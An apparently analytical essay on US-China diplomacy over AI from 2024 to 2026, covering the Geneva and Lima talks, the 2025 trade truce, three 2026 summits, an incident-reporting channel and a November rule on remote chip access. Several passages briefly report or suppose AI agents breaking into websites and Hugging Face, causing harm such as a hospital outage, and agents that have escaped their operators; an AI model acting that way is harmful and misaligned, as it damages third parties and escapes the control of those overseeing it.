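American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks achieved little. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips.

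McGuire gives much the same account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he isn't a neutral source. But he points out that Chinese companies and leaders have often said publicly that the chip controls are the biggest constraint on their AI development, so it would be surprising if their diplomats had not raised the controls.

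That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human being, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, describes the statement as brief and non-binding. Unlike the Geneva talks, it committed both governments to a form of restraint, though probably one that neither found hard to accept. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are likely to be the only military field in which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

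### The 2025 truce

In 2025 China answered Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths. China Focus estimates that China produces roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply. In late September Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list, and in October Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to suspend both new measures for a year.

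This conditional offer worked. Each government suspended controls that the other wanted lifted, and either could restore its own within days if the other cheated. The threat of these controls had helped to produce the truce and also helped to maintain it. Neither government needed inspectors, because companies would soon notice if their licences or shipments stopped.

An AI pause would be harder to arrange than the trade truce. A secret training run doesn't delay shipments, so the other country could miss it, and a country that paused while its rival trained couldn't get the lost months back. The truce also limited only trade measures, and it didn't settle all of those. In September 2026 the White House was still asking for rare earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The two leaders extended the truce that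 month by two months, to 10 January 2027.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up joint boards on trade and investment. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed it in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this private diplomacy with Trump's public remarks. On the day of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

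The Washington summit produced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which officials would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both. When the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

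Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested they might start with AI agents that break into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

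A working channel could help protect a later agreement, though it would not stop either country from building anything. If country A detected an attack by country B's agents, it could ask whether they had escaped instead of assuming that B was cheating. By November, the plan had made little progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope still unclear.

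Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced the "joint guardrails", and Bessent described the unwritten understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions. Earlier in the month, Bessent had said both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

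The military understanding isn't confined to nuclear weapons, so if both armed forces followed it, it would go further than McGuire thought likely. But TechRadar points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who spent a few seconds approving each of a hundred targets chosen by a machine might comply with the wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

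| Step | Communication | Restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | – | Humans decide on nuclear use; non-binding |
| Truce, autumn 2025 | – | Both sides suspend some export controls; no limit on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and planned incident channel | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Further talks promised | Humans involved in major military operations; unwritten |

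### The November rule on rented chips

American export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many could still rent them in data centres outside China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November.

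According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres that share work count as one. If a data centre starts providing such access later, it needs permission even for chips it already has. Suppliers must also get licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

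TechCrunch estimates that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Based on the calculation in the section on verification, 750 H100s would take just under six weeks to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips at one site for a modest training run, but it would struggle to train a leading model there.

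This rule is pressure, but it isn't a threat in Schelling's sense, because the announcement names nothing Beijing could do to regain access. The rule weakens China's AI companies whatever their government does, so it gives Beijing a grievance and a reason to build its own chips but no reason to accept limits. To turn the rule into leverage, Washington would have to attach a demand and promise to ease the rule if Beijing met it.

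Beijing may also doubt that the rule will last. The Commerce Department issued it, but the announcement says it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The law firm adds that the department used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A court might therefore strike the rule down. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably wait to see whose view prevails.

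### What Chinese officials and scholars say

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and Beijing warned on 17 November of countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Yet the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting left out chip restrictions. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites the official news agency's report that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had said almost the same in Washington in September.

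In his reported remarks on these two occasions, Xi neither proposed nor rejected a slowdown. Trump claimed in September that China also wanted to leave AI as it was, but that was his description of Beijing's position. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse any limit that would stop it from closing the gap with the United States. This is plausible because a freeze at current levels would leave China behind.

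Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the Washington summit. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A government that holds this view may see a proposed cap on training as another export control.

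Chinese scholars quoted after the Shenzhen meeting mostly wanted to keep the relationship stable. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that strategic competition between the two countries "cannot be easily changed" and that domestic politics should not take the relationship hostage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted the leaders' agreements turned into working arrangements, so that presidents would not have to intervene in every dispute. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the chip rule was a new source of friction and that the United States should take concrete steps to address it. None of them suggested that American pressure was making China more willing to accept limits, though scholars in China would be unlikely to say so to the press.

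China has become more active on AI safety at home. Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. China Focus cites a report that Beijing published as many national standards on AI safety in the first half of 2025 as it had from 2022 to 2024. These steps suggest that some Chinese institutions take the danger seriously, but a rival can't learn from the standards what China would give up to reduce it.

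### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

Shortly before the Beijing summit, McGuire wrote that China would not negotiate in good faith while it believed it could catch up, and he estimated that it was only eight months behind. He also said that China would see any agreement to limit its AI as arms control, which it distrusts. He reports that Chinese military strategists have blamed arms control concessions for helping to weaken the Soviet Union. If they have the INF Treaty in mind, they may see it as a warning, even though American supporters of bargaining chips consider it a success.

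McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's position. Washington could loosen its chip controls and let China catch up, but it would then have to hope that China kept its promises. It could wait for a disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened the superpowers, which signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within a year. Or it could close every gap in the export controls and make the American lead as wide as possible. He prefers the last option, which he calls "maximum pressure".

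He believes that tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, because he expects Chinese companies to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. If China were falling further behind and saw American AI as a profound danger, it would welcome even modest limits on American systems. It would also be more likely to comply, because superior American AI would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

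McGuire would keep export controls off the agenda of any talks, so China could not get chips by making concessions on AI. The United States would instead have to offer a limit on its own AI. His plan therefore depends on American leaders being willing to accept that limit after their country has gained a commanding lead.

### Whether a wider lead makes a deal easier

Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 10 points and the loser gets nothing, and a race has a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The two countries could instead divide the 10 points by agreement. If the United States has a 65 per cent chance of winning a race that ends safely, racing is worth 5.2 points to the United States (0.8 × 6.5) and 2.8 points to China (0.8 × 3.5).

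| Beliefs about who would win | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Points left to bargain over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both give the United States 65% | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Both give the United States 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| The United States gives itself 65%, and China gives itself 65% | 5.2 | 5.2 | None |

When both countries agree about who is ahead, a wider lead makes China willing to accept less and the United States demand more by the same amount, so the range of deals both would accept doesn't grow. For example, a split of 6 points for the United States and 4 for China would suit both with the narrow lead, but the United States would reject it with the wide one.

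McGuire's argument works better in the last row, where each country expects to win and no terms suit both. A lead too wide for Beijing to deny could remove its false confidence and restore the 2 points of room for agreement, so the most important part of his case is his claim that China believes it can still catch up. Even then, China would have to settle for no more than 2.8 points. An agreement on such terms might hardly restrain the United States, whose laboratories would be closest to building a dangerous system.

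Trump's remarks in September suggest that the leading country's reluctance is a real problem. He said that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. If he believed this, he already thought the lead was close to the size McGuire wants. He concluded that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Two months later, though, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", while still claiming a large lead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article for The Epoch Times, also records his condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In the same week he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". So a leader who feels far ahead may accept some rules, but perhaps not ones that would cost him the lead.

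McGuire's claim has little historical support. In 1946 the United States had the widest possible lead, as the only country with atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes a similar reaction to American chip controls. Within a year of Washington tightening them, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones, which the controls were meant to prevent. Making phone chips is much less demanding than filling a data centre with AI chips, and McGuire's 2 per cent figure suggests that the controls still hurt China. But according to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

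The China Focus essay judges such pressure by three conditions from the political scientist William Norris. Economic leverage works only if the target needs the trade more than the sender does, can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere and can accept the concession. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Advanced AI chips are probably harder to replace than most goods, at least for now. It is less clear that China needs the trade more than the United States does, since it could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. The third condition is the hardest for McGuire's plan to meet, because he wants Beijing to give up its hope of catching up, and Beijing may regard catching up as vital to its security.

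A wide lead would also make China more afraid of what Washington might do after an agreement. McGuire explains why China would fear the consequences of cheating but gives no comparable reason for the United States to keep its word, so his plan leaves the assurance problem unsolved.

### Easing chip controls in return for safety

Washington could instead offer China more chips in exchange for accepting limits or stronger safety measures. This would address what Beijing has asked for since Geneva and give China a benefit it could lose by cheating. Friedman's proposal to trade limited inspections for some relief from export controls is a small version of this idea.

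Singer and McGuire both reject such a trade, though they disagree about much else. McGuire objects mainly that it would strengthen China before anyone knew whether China would comply. China could abandon its safety commitments overnight and keep using the chips for years. Washington would have given up its leverage at the start, and a renewed ban would be less of a threat to China if it had caught up by then.

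Rented chips would avoid part of this problem. If Chinese companies used American chips in Malaysia, the operator could cut them off within hours of a violation, though the companies would keep any models they had already trained. The November rule requires a licence for this kind of access but does not ban it, so Washington could in principle license it month by month while inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to an agreed limit. No official has proposed this, and the rule's supporters would object that it reopens the gap they have just closed.

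It is also uncertain how much Beijing would value an offer of chips. Washington already licenses sales of the H200 without any announced safety condition, and Chinese buyers don't seem to want many. Beijing might still want better chips, or far more of them. But if it is determined to stop depending on the United States, it may not concede much for chips that Washington can withhold again.

### Keeping safety talks apart from trade

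Singer wants the two governments to discuss only the most extreme risks and to leave chips out of the talks. They could begin by comparing how they test models for dangerous abilities, for example how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold details that could help the other, such as how it gets models to reveal sensitive data. He argues that either country's models could cause a catastrophe anywhere, so each country gains if the other tests its models well. Each government therefore has a reason to share testing methods without being threatened or paid.

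McGuire also wants talks to exclude export controls but, unlike Singer, he thinks talks will not change Beijing's mind without growing pressure. At a panel covered by VOA, he said September's results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

The events of November gave some support to both. Talks went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. China had raised export controls in Geneva, but this time it did not demand changes to the new rule before discussing safety. However, the November talks led only to further talks and an understanding that is easy to keep.

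Amir offers a possible explanation in his article. He argues that some restraints help a country whatever its rival does. An army that lets its machines escalate a fight endangers itself first, and a crisis line protects both sides from a war neither wants. He proposed starting with crisis communication and human control over lethal force, and Trump and Xi have moved towards both. But each side gains by breaking a cap on training, so success with the easier measures doesn't show that separate talks could produce a cap.

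Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council in September that governments could start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's commitments and work up to harder agreements. This might give Washington and Beijing some practice in verification. But neither government would lose an advantage over the other by accepting such a ban, so each would still have to decide later whether to give up something it valued.

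### Why the causes are hard to separate

In 2026 the United States and China moved closer on AI while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power, but the chip controls were not the only possible cause. AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Trump replaced his cyber director after growing technical outages, and his party lost ground in the midterm elections. The two presidents also met three times, and each had trade deals to protect. The November rule may itself owe something to a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying, which came just before it.

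The countries agreed on the incident channel in September, before the rule on rented chips, so that rule can't have caused the agreement, though the older controls might have helped. Trump's public position changed the most between September and November, from refusing to slow down to announcing joint guardrails, while Xi said much the same thing both times. American pressure on China does not explain a change in the American position. The AI incidents might explain it, as might the elections or Trump's wish to announce a success from his trip. If the incidents were the cause, that would fit McGuire's preferred strategy less well than his remark that disasters make governments cooperate.

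None of these explanations is easy to test without a written agreement whose terms and bargaining history researchers could compare. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). As of early December, they had not yet met there. The trade truce is due to end less than four weeks after the summit. Beijing could then restore its rare earth controls in response to the November rule, or the two governments could extend the truce again and leave the chip dispute unresolved.
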